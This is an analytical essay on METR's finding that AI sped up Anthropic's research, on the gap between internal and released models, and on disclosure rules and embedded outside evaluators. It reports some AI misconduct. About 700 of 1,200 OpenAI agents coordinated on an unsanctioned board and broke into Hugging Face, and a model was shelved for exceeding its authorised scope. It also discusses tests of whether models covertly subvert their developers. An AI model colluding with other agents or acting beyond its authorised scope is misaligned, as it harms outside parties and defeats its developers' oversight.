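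The evidence could mislead in either direction. The index consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work at OpenAI and Google suggests that benchmark gains can greatly exceed gains in real work. He couldn't make the same comparison for Anthropic because, he complains, it hasn't released data of the same detail and quality.

METR also found evidence that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, improvement in AI's test scores has not sped up much, according to Rodriguez, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. One possible reason is that the tests have saturated.

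These errors may not cancel out. A reader who mainly cares about AI's ability to do research has to decide whether research is more like the checkable tasks on the index or the messier work Naam describes, and the published part of METR's report is little help here.

### The redactions and the reaction to them

Besides the bottleneck analysis, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, the forecasts for future models and the detailed description of the data METR had received. The redactions also kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

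Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the day the report came out. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

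The argument is strong for a training method that a competitor could copy. It is weaker for a total, such as a month-by-month estimate of AI's share of the acceleration, although even totals can reveal something. A company acting only out of commercial interest would have redacted much the same material, so an outsider can infer little about Anthropic's motive from the redactions. However, Anthropic left in findings that reflected badly on its Risk Report, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply protecting its reputation.

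Anthropic also redacted Researcher L's preferred explanation, which would have strengthened the sceptics' case against acceleration. METR concedes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. A reader with the full 100 pages might therefore have reached a different conclusion from METR's.

Cotra was nearly in the position of an ordinary reader, because she took no part in her colleagues' project and did not see the unredacted report. She wrote that the debate most urgently needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones was blunter, writing that the report "is missing too much".

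thezvi was unsurprised by the results and made only minor changes to his views. In thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks why anyone needed METR's researchers to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. He also worries that some people have overreacted and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

In answer to his question, both companies have an interest in convincing investors that they are moving fast, but METR's team, by his own account, had not expected a substantial acceleration. People are more credible when their findings contradict their expectations than when they confirm them. Greenblatt, who had forecast a much smaller speed-up, said after reading the report that he had been seriously wrong. But because the report changed his mind, his agreement doesn't independently confirm it, and the number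 of forecasters persuaded this way shouldn't make anyone more confident in the twofold figure.

### What readers can check without the redacted evidence

Readers can check the change in slope for released models. nostalgebraist sees it in the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index, without using Anthropic's internal scores. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test whether the acceleration merely reflected Anthropic's position relative to other companies. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. These checks support a change of pace at Anthropic but don't identify the cause.

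The scores of unreleased models are harder, but not always impossible, to verify. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks' progress at the current rate. He infers that each pair comes from the same underlying model. If he is right, outsiders can test the public counterparts to see whether the two unreleased models' scores are believable. He found no such counterpart for Model 4.

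Future releases will test the pace. If METR's line is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising by about 29 points a year. If Ord is right that the underlying acceleration is 1.4, they should rise by about 21. With an error of 2 points in each score, as in the earlier example, observers could tell the two rates apart after about nine months, in the summer of 2027. Anthropic could make this test useless by slowing down or by withholding its best models.

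Readers can judge whether it is plausible that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, but no future score will let them verify it. For AI to make progress 1.8 times as fast, Greenblatt's formula requires an uplift of about 2.9. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents was 2.5, based on code from the second quarter of 2026, and the models have improved since. The two figures agree reasonably well, although Kwa also works at METR. With the sceptical estimate of 1.6 that came out of the debate over his method, AI would have made progress only 1.3 times as fast, about 30% of a doubling.

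## Thresholds that unreleased models would cross first

METR could put three unreleased models on its chart because Anthropic chose to share their scores. Most outsiders can test only the models a company has released, while the company's researchers often have a more capable one. So the first model to cross a capability threshold will probably do so inside a company, before any release.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an early report on this concern by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argued that AI companies would deploy their most advanced systems internally first, making internal deployment a key source of both benefits and risks. Three months earlier, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had argued that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while only the company's staff are using it. Cars and toys mainly endanger the buyer, so testing them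 just before release makes sense. For AI models, METR wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

### Why companies can do more than their released models suggest

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies typically use their most capable systems internally for weeks or months before release, and may never release some of them. The Indian Express reports that METR's list of Anthropic models included an unreleased one from 2022. Staff may also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters, so even a released model can perform differently in public tests than it does internally. On the page for Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for instance, most of the scores for its sister model, Fable 5.2, come from tests with the safeguards on.

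Companies can also use far more computing power on each task. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that extra computing when a model is used can raise its effective capability well beyond what its training would suggest. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 5% of attempts. An outsider who tries once will probably fail, but a company that makes 100 independent attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. If a program can recognise a correct answer, nobody has to read the other attempts. The advantage is much smaller when a person has to judge every answer.

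The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, offhandedly estimated the difference in computing at roughly 10,000-fold. OpenAI's figures suggest that this is too high for a typical researcher. Using $200 worth of AI a month works out to less than $7 a day. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used about 360 times that much, and a researcher at the 90th percentile about 3,500 times. Outsiders with enough money could match that spending on any released model.

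Outsiders couldn't buy the company's codebase, records of past experiments or permission to start a training run. An agent with all three can test its own idea overnight, while the same model in a public product can only write the script. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that Anthropic came to use that model quite broadly, often with more autonomy and less human interaction than earlier models. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, as internally deployed, even if the public can use it too. This definition is more useful for self-improvement than one limited to unreleased models, because releasing a model doesn't give outsiders the company's tools.

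### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a gap between internal use and public knowledge.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic gives its staff an early version | 0 |
| March | METR evaluates the model | 5 to 35 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces it, without a general release | 42 |
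| 8 May | METR adds it to its public chart | 73 |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a 24-hour review of its behaviour before widespread internal use, the first such review the company had arranged. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage Anthropic's own infrastructure. It partly met what METR had asked for a year earlier, though one day is short for a model that Anthropic already suspected was much more capable than its predecessors.

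Anthropic's February Risk Report covered no model stronger than Claude Opus 4.6. Staff got access to a stronger one on the day the third version of the company's safety policy took effect, so the report was out of date almost immediately as a description of the company's best AI.

The gap between Mythos Preview and publicly available models depended on the test. According to figures that R&D World took from the system card, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, compared with 57.7% for the best public model listed. On GPQA Diamond, a nearly saturated set of science questions, it led by only 94.5% to 94.3%.

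Before the announcement, Anthropic gave the model to government organisations and other testers, and METR had it in March. The public first got Anthropic's own scores and its judgement that the model did not cross the threshold for AI research. Anthropic attributed the unusually large gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research, but it was less confident in its conclusion about the threshold than it had been for any earlier model. METR published its estimate, which was only a lower bound, a month later.

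Under the terms of access, selected partners could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity, so they were poorly placed to check its research ability. No one else had access to the model.

Outsiders had much less information about OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, and it came from the press. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

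A model with that fault is also risky to use near a company's research code, so OpenAI may have restricted its own researchers' access as well. The shelving therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI kept a useful research tool to itself. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November. If Astra was essentially a corrected GPT-6.1, the public waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned. If it was a substantially different model, outsiders may never be able to test the one OpenAI shelved.

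### How long models stay inside

Companies rarely publish the date they first used a model internally. For most models, outsiders must rely on the date an invited tester first got a version, which gives only a minimum for how long the company had the model before release.

| Model | Earliest known use or testing | Public release | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months of internal use | March 2023 | About 6 months |
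| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | None | 6 weeks to announcement |
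| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training finished in July 2026 | None by early November | Over 3 months |

The rows from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 rely on miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude Opus 4.6 compiled and a person spot-checked, so they are only a guide. The known minimum for released models ranges from one week to about six months. There is no upper limit for models that are never released.

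Delaney and colleagues think that the internal-only period has shortened since GPT-4, but the shorter gaps in the table are not comparable with the GPT-4 figure. The GPT-4 figure describes internal use, while the shorter gaps start when outside testers got access, and staff probably had most of those models earlier. They acknowledge in a note that GPT-5 may have been tested internally for longer than the three weeks they cite. Mythos Preview is the only later model in the table with a known date of first internal use, and one model is not enough to establish a trend.

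### What a fixed delay hides

For the same delay, the gap between internal and public models is larger when AI improves faster. If the time horizon doubles every D months and outsiders are g months behind, the internal horizon is 2^(g/D) times the public one.

| Gap | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.61 |
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.68 | 2.83 |
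| 6 months | 1.81 | 2.83 | 8 |

Suppose the best public model has a horizon of 40 hours and the gap is three months. The internal horizon is about 67 hours if horizons double every four months, and 113 hours if they double every two. A regulator that wanted to act when an internal model reached 100 hours would have to act when public models reached about 59 hours in the first case and 35 in the second. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, companies would have to cut the gap from three months to six weeks to keep the internal horizon at 1.68 times the public one.

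This worsens what Clymer and colleagues call "adaptation lag", in which safety and governance measures fall behind quickly changing capabilities. A government that needs six months to pass a rule will still need six months when models improve faster.

Shorter gaps can offset faster progress. At a seven-month doubling time, the six months before GPT-4's release would have hidden about a 1.8-fold increase. At a four-month doubling time, the six weeks before Mythos Preview's announcement hid only about a 1.3-fold increase. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because one ends at a release and the other at an announcement. Mythos Preview had been in use for 2.4 months by the time METR's estimate appeared on the public chart, long enough to hide about a 1.5-fold increase.

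The formula also assumes smooth progress, whereas companies improve their models in steps. The gap may be close to zero on release day and open up again when the next model finishes training. An old internal model also may not be far ahead of public ones. According to dprkay's comparison, two of Anthropic's unreleased models were only about three weeks ahead of their public counterparts. The three-month figure is therefore an illustration of what a delay can do, not an estimate of how far ahead companies are now.

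### Whether the gap is likely to widen

Competition is the main reason to expect quick releases. A company that holds back its best model loses sales and may lose customers to rivals. Frontier companies also need revenue to pay for chips. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If a new model would have raised that by 10%, holding it back for three months would have cost over a billion dollars in revenue.

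Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that substantially speed up AI research, because competitors could use them too. Competitors could also train on a released model's answers. A company can sell a model while using it for its own research, so the value of private use is not by itself a reason to withhold the model. Withholding it gives the company a research advantage only if release would help rivals more than the revenue would help the company, or if serving customers would take chips away from research.

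R&D World argues that a shortage of computing power, as well as the danger of cyberattacks, probably influenced Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos Preview. It points out that Anthropic had just stopped subscribers from using outside agent software, and that OpenAI had closed its video product Sora to free chips for other work. These events show that computing power was scarce, but not that the shortage determined how Anthropic released the model. Anthropic gave cybersecurity as its reason and said its safety policy had not required it to withhold the model.

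METR concedes that keeping a model's existence or capabilities secret provides some security, presumably because thieves are less likely to look for something they don't know about. But secrecy also keeps the public from preparing for what the model can do. METR gives the example of an image generator without safeguards. If people know it exists, they can be suspicious of photorealistic images, but if it stays secret, its users can deceive them more easily.

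Charnock and colleagues add that disclosure itself could speed up a race. If a company reveals that it has moved a lot of computing to internal use, its competitors may feel compelled to do the same. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report on similar grounds. This concern is a good reason to withhold technical details but a weaker reason to hide a model's existence, because competitors already assume that every frontier company has a next model.

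Anthropic showed with Mythos Preview that a company can describe a model without releasing it. The card ran to more than 200 pages and included the date of first internal use. Outsiders still had to trust nearly all of it, but they at least knew that Anthropic's best model was no longer one the public could use. The gap in public knowledge could therefore shrink even if the gap in access widened. However, Anthropic decided when to publish, and it published nothing for six weeks.

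### Which capabilities would stay hidden longest

The capabilities AI needs for research differ in how soon companies acquire them and how easily outsiders can notice them. Five important ones probably come in roughly the following order.

| Capability | Inside companies in 2026 | What outsiders can see | Basis for the placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Largely automated at Anthropic | Test scores, once a model is out | Company figures and outside tests |
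| Running and debugging experiments | Partly automated at OpenAI | Small experiments, but not large training runs | Company figures and one small outside test |
| Coordinating many agents | Documented in a few cases | Little, unless the agents affect others | Mostly inference |
| Choosing the next experiment | Early signs | Expert grading of released models | Mixed evidence |
| Setting research direction | Still done by people | Almost nothing | Mostly inference |

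The strongest evidence suggests that unreleased models would cross coding thresholds first. METR published its Frontier Risk Report on 19 May 2026, after getting access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. In its summary, METR reports that agents did significant engineering at AI companies and that, where progress was easy to verify, they completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. The evidence included MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Outsiders can run tests like this as soon as they have the model, so any delay in noticing a new coding ability comes mostly from the delay in release.

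An agent's ability to run experiments is harder for outsiders to observe. OpenAI's agents were much better at monitoring training runs than at launching them. The agents in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues did all the engineering for small studies, which shows that outsiders can test part of this ability. But outsiders can't reproduce a fault that appears only when thousands of chips train one model. A company would therefore know that an agent could fix faults in its largest training runs well before anyone else could confirm it.

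The best-known evidence of large-scale coordination comes from the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Outsiders found out because the victim was another company. The same number of agents working together on ordinary research would leave no trace outside the developer.

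The incident also doesn't establish how well agents coordinate research, because coordinating an attack is a different task. An independent test would be expensive. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent $3,000 of model credit, so a thousand agents would cost $3 million, not counting chips for experiments. The order here, with coordination after experiments, is inferred from the extra computing and supervision that coordination requires, and companies may well have acquired the two abilities together.

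Choosing the next experiment probably comes later. METR found that the internal agents of early 2026 were significantly weaker on challenges that needed strategic judgement. Claude had improved on Anthropic's test of choosing the next step, though the test covered only moments the company had selected. By November, some OpenAI researchers were crediting Codex with helping on ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra. The order could be different for problems with a clear score. Anthropic's agents made rapid progress on supervising stronger models once people had given them a target, while debugging a messy system may still need a person who knows its history.

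It is hard for outside observers to tell whether a model is choosing which experiments to run, because a good experiment looks the same whether a person or a model proposed it. Shadow evaluations can directly test a model's ability to make these choices, but only if the evaluators can use the model.

Setting research direction would probably be the last threshold crossed, though this is mainly an inference. It involves the longest wait for feedback, and in September OpenAI still said that people set its priorities. It would also be the easiest capability for outsiders to miss. Suppose an internal model started choosing a company's research programme in January, and the next model finished training in July and was released in October. Outsiders could first measure the result nine months after the change. Even if the scores were unusually high, they would still have to ask the company whether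 a model had chosen the programme.

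## What disclosure would let outsiders check

If a model started choosing a company's research programme, outsiders would probably learn of it only if the company told them. A law could require the company to disclose it, companies could agree on standard measurements, or evaluators could work inside the company and report what they find. METR's finding that Anthropic had probably doubled its pace by October 2026 is a useful test of these routes. The faster trend had begun about a year before METR published.

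### What the law makes companies report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes closest to the subject because it covers models used only by a company's staff. Chan and colleagues quote the clause requiring each large frontier developer to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must publish this description and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

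The law defines catastrophic risk by harm, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It doesn't require anyone to report how fast models are improving. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from the July models was low, so an accurate summary could have left out their pace of improvement. If Anthropic had included the July figure of 1.97, state officials could have had it within about three months, but the public would still have had to wait for METR.

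The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market and largely leaves out those used purely for internal processes. When companies that signed the accompanying code of practice release their most powerful models, they report on the risks to the EU's AI Office, which keeps the full reports confidential. The office would probably have received nothing on the three unreleased models that raised METR's estimate to 1.9. Chan and colleagues note that the Act requires some disclosure of training compute, which many companies stopped publishing in 2024. If officials had some other reason to suspect a faster pace, they could use that disclosure to test whether computing power explains it.

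New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to have revealed anything about Anthropic's pace in 2026.

In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. METR had started its assessment at Anthropic about seven weeks before the signing, so the assessment wasn't a result of the accord. A company could keep the pledge by hiring an auditor who never looks at the pace of research.

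Anthropic disclosed more under securities law, which is not specific to AI, than under any of these. It told investors on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI research, but it gave no figure for its pace.

A fairly narrow law could close much of the gap by requiring each company to report its own estimate of its pace every quarter, with the baseline and margin of error. Anthropic already had the figures for such an estimate in July, so complying would not have required new research.

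### GovAI's metrics

Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), published their 14 metrics in March 2026. Eight bear directly on how far AI has taken over research or how fast research is progressing. Chan and colleagues rate each for how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive the result would be.

| Metric | What the company would report | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
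|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Scores on AI research tasks | High | Low |
| Human-AI comparisons | Results for people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps | High | Low |
| Time allocation | Share of researchers' time spent on each activity | Moderate | Low to moderate |
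| Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority, and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Compute distribution | Computing used for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |

The metrics companies already tend to publish, evaluations and staff surveys, are the two that are easiest to collect and least sensitive. Outsiders would learn much more about what AI is doing inside a company from its compute distribution, the only one of the eight metrics with a high sensitivity rating.

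GovAI suggests that governments develop systems for confidentially collecting data on compute distribution, capital share, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI tries to subvert research. The case for keeping capital share confidential looks weak now that anyone can use investors' documents to estimate a minimum for Anthropic.

Some of these metrics would fix specific weaknesses in the evidence outsiders have. For example, outsiders have to guess how much computing power went into a model, but the company knows. If the company reported compute efficiency from its own records and the pace of improvement doubled, the change would be hard to miss after six months.

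The company would also have to state the scale of its tests. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of computing power and 26 times as efficient at 30 times that level. A company could therefore report a large rise in efficiency just by training bigger models. It could also greatly reduce the computing power needed to reach a fixed score without raising the best achievable score.

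GovAI proposes that headcount figures exclude product, sales and legal staff and list each research team separately. This would have helped with Anthropic, for which outsiders can estimate only the total. GovAI also proposes using salaries or computing budgets to estimate whether researchers' performance is becoming more uneven. If a few researchers who direct many agents well now receive most of the computing power, AI has probably changed the work even if nobody has left.

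Compute distribution is most informative as a ratio of internal use to customer use. Suppose a company's internal agents used 5 units of computing last year and its customers used 40. If those figures rise to 20 and 160, the company has grown but the ratio is still one in eight. If they rise to 80 and 160, the ratio is one in two, and a much larger share of the company's computing is going to its own agents.

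To measure how researchers spend their time, GovAI proposes software that monitors their screens and sorts their work into activities such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting an AI or checking its output. The company would publish the mean and median share of time spent on each activity. If the share spent checking AI output rose from 5% to 40%, for example, outsiders would have good evidence that AI was doing much of the work and that human review was becoming the bottleneck. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the screen, and many researchers would presumably object to it.

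Surveys avoid that problem, but they rely on people's judgement of their own speed, which is prone to error. Chan and colleagues also point out that once AI has completely taken over a task, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers. Uplift could then seem to level off while automation was still advancing.

Human-AI comparisons need careful design for a similar reason. If a person and an AI together beat the AI alone, people still add something, but what they add depends on the rules of the test. If the person mainly reviews the AI's work, the result suggests that human review is still worthwhile, but if the two split the work and never confer, the result doesn't show whether review helps. These trials are expensive because companies must recruit skilled people, though adding a team of AI agents costs very little when human results already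 exist.

### What the metrics would have shown at Anthropic

METR's data from Anthropic largely overlapped with GovAI's list. A company that reported GovAI's metrics every quarter would therefore give readers much of what METR had, though not the interviews or forecasts. If such reports had included unreleased models, a reader could probably have seen the steeper line by the summer of 2026.

None of the metrics isolates AI's contribution to the acceleration, but together they can rule out some explanations. If headcount and training compute kept growing at their old rates while scores rose twice as fast as before, neither hiring nor larger training runs would be a good explanation, though a breakthrough by human researchers could still be one.

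Many of the metrics also lag, and Chan and colleagues warn that much of the opportunity to respond may have passed by the time a worrying trend appears. They describe a case that would be particularly easy to miss, in which AI does nearly everything but people still set the research direction, which limits the pace of progress. The metrics would then show heavy automation and little acceleration. If AI took over that last task, progress could speed up dramatically while the share of work done by AI barely changed.

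### Public totals and private figures

Companies would be less reluctant to report sensitive figures if nobody could trace them to a particular company. Ajeya Cotra has suggested that a third party collect the figures and publish aggregates for the whole industry. GovAI mentions aggregates as an option for governments too.

Aggregate figures work badly for a threshold that one company may cross first. Suppose three companies are improving their models at 2, 1.2 and 1 times their old pace. The average is 1.4, and a reader would conclude that no company was close to doubling its pace. The average also only partly hides the companies' individual figures, because the second company can subtract its own figure from the total and learn that its two rivals' figures add up to 3.

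Publishing the highest figure without naming the company would fix the first problem. Readers would learn that some company had reached 2, although with so few frontier companies they would soon guess which one. I think that is acceptable for a threshold meant to warn the public, but it weakens the promise of anonymity that was supposed to persuade companies to participate.

OpenAI has called for mandatory public tracking. OpenAI and Anthropic can currently stop publishing whenever their numbers become awkward, and a legal duty would address that. It would also spare the more open company the disadvantage of being the only one to reveal its position. But mandatory figures would still come from the companies' own records, so somebody would have to check them.

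### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since set up quite different arrangements.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

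OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, gives the terms and quotes both OpenAI and Apollo. Evaluators get access to some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training.

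| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of internal risk assessment teams | What the evaluation needs |
| Main subject | Risk assessments | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Company's power over the report | Can require narrowly defined redactions, but cannot veto findings | Can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
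| Evaluator's answer | Can publicly question a redaction without revealing its content | Can explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the White House accord. On the published terms, thezvi is right about the gap, since access to what an evaluation needs is narrower than access to what an employee can see. An evaluator who can look around may find a problem that nobody had thought to put in the plan.

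The subject of the evaluations matters even more for self-improvement thresholds. OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo will test four claims, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo could test all four without learning whether OpenAI's research had sped up.

Apollo's rule on interviews would also have changed METR's Anthropic report if it had applied there. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI declines to attest. Much of what METR could publish about how AI was helping Anthropic came from researchers describing their own work, and an evaluator can rarely establish independently that, for example, a promising idea came from trying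 ten suggestions on Claude.

Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture makes it harder to conclude that AI caused an acceleration. Evaluators have to rule out other causes, and a better architecture is an obvious one. They could still ask staff about the architecture or look for a sudden jump in efficiency, but they would be relying on the company for part of the answer.

Continuing access should shorten the wait for corrections. METR's correction of the August Risk Report took 12 weeks. A team that already had desks, accounts and the private figures could have objected within days, assuming the company didn't use its redaction power to delay publication.

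### Terms, tiers and payment

The terms came out of a dispute. Earlier in the week of Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews matter because a researcher may be reluctant to contradict the company's account in front of a manager.

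Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. The third tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access.

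A first-tier review is weak evidence about a threshold, even if the evaluator is excellent. If the company can block publication, the public sees only the reviews the company approved, and can't tell whether ten favourable reviews were the only ones carried out or ten out of fifteen.

METR publishes a statement about redactions with its reports. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing else important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement lets readers trust a summary much more, but the evaluator must know enough to make it. When METR first reviewed Anthropic's February report, it did not examine whether the company was right to leave out the non-public evidence.

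Payment is less of a problem for METR than for commercial firms because METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to turn down a company's terms.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for evaluation work by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. An evaluator who could lose a much larger contract by publishing bad news has a reason to soften it. Direct payment alone needn't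 disqualify an evaluator, since companies also pay the auditors of their accounts.

The companies also choose their evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. The same method would suit a self-improvement threshold. A company could claim, for instance, that its pace was below 1.5 times a stated baseline. An evaluator would then have to report whether the evidence supported that number, a requirement that would have made "less than a factor of 2" much harder to publish.

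### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's original report, which cited people familiar with the matter who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

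Two of them linked their dismissal to contact with evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him verbally, without giving details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

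OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, and that it dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter and remained committed to outside evaluators.

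The public evidence isn't enough to tell which account is right. OpenAI has not described what the researchers shared, and it may have legitimate reasons for that. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI didn't end the relationship. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, run with Redwood Research, and METR was among the four evaluators that signed in November.

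The effect on the remaining staff could be more lasting. An employee who doesn't know what they are allowed to say will probably say less, even in an interview that the company has approved. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act, but it doesn't list private evaluators. A written rule on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator would help both sides, since the company could enforce it and employees could rely on it.

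### Secrets, rivals, gaming and cost

Leaks of trade secrets are a serious concern, and the risk grows as more organisations hold the secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and increased its security spending.

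Evaluators can limit what there is to steal. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Keeping the evidence on the company's own hardware, as Anthropic's arrangement seems to allow, would further reduce the risk of theft. This is an advantage of embedded evaluators over a system in which companies send their data to a regulator.

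Even totals can help rivals. If a company reported that its agents used 30% of its research computing and that its research pace had doubled, rivals would have a strong hint about where to spend their money.

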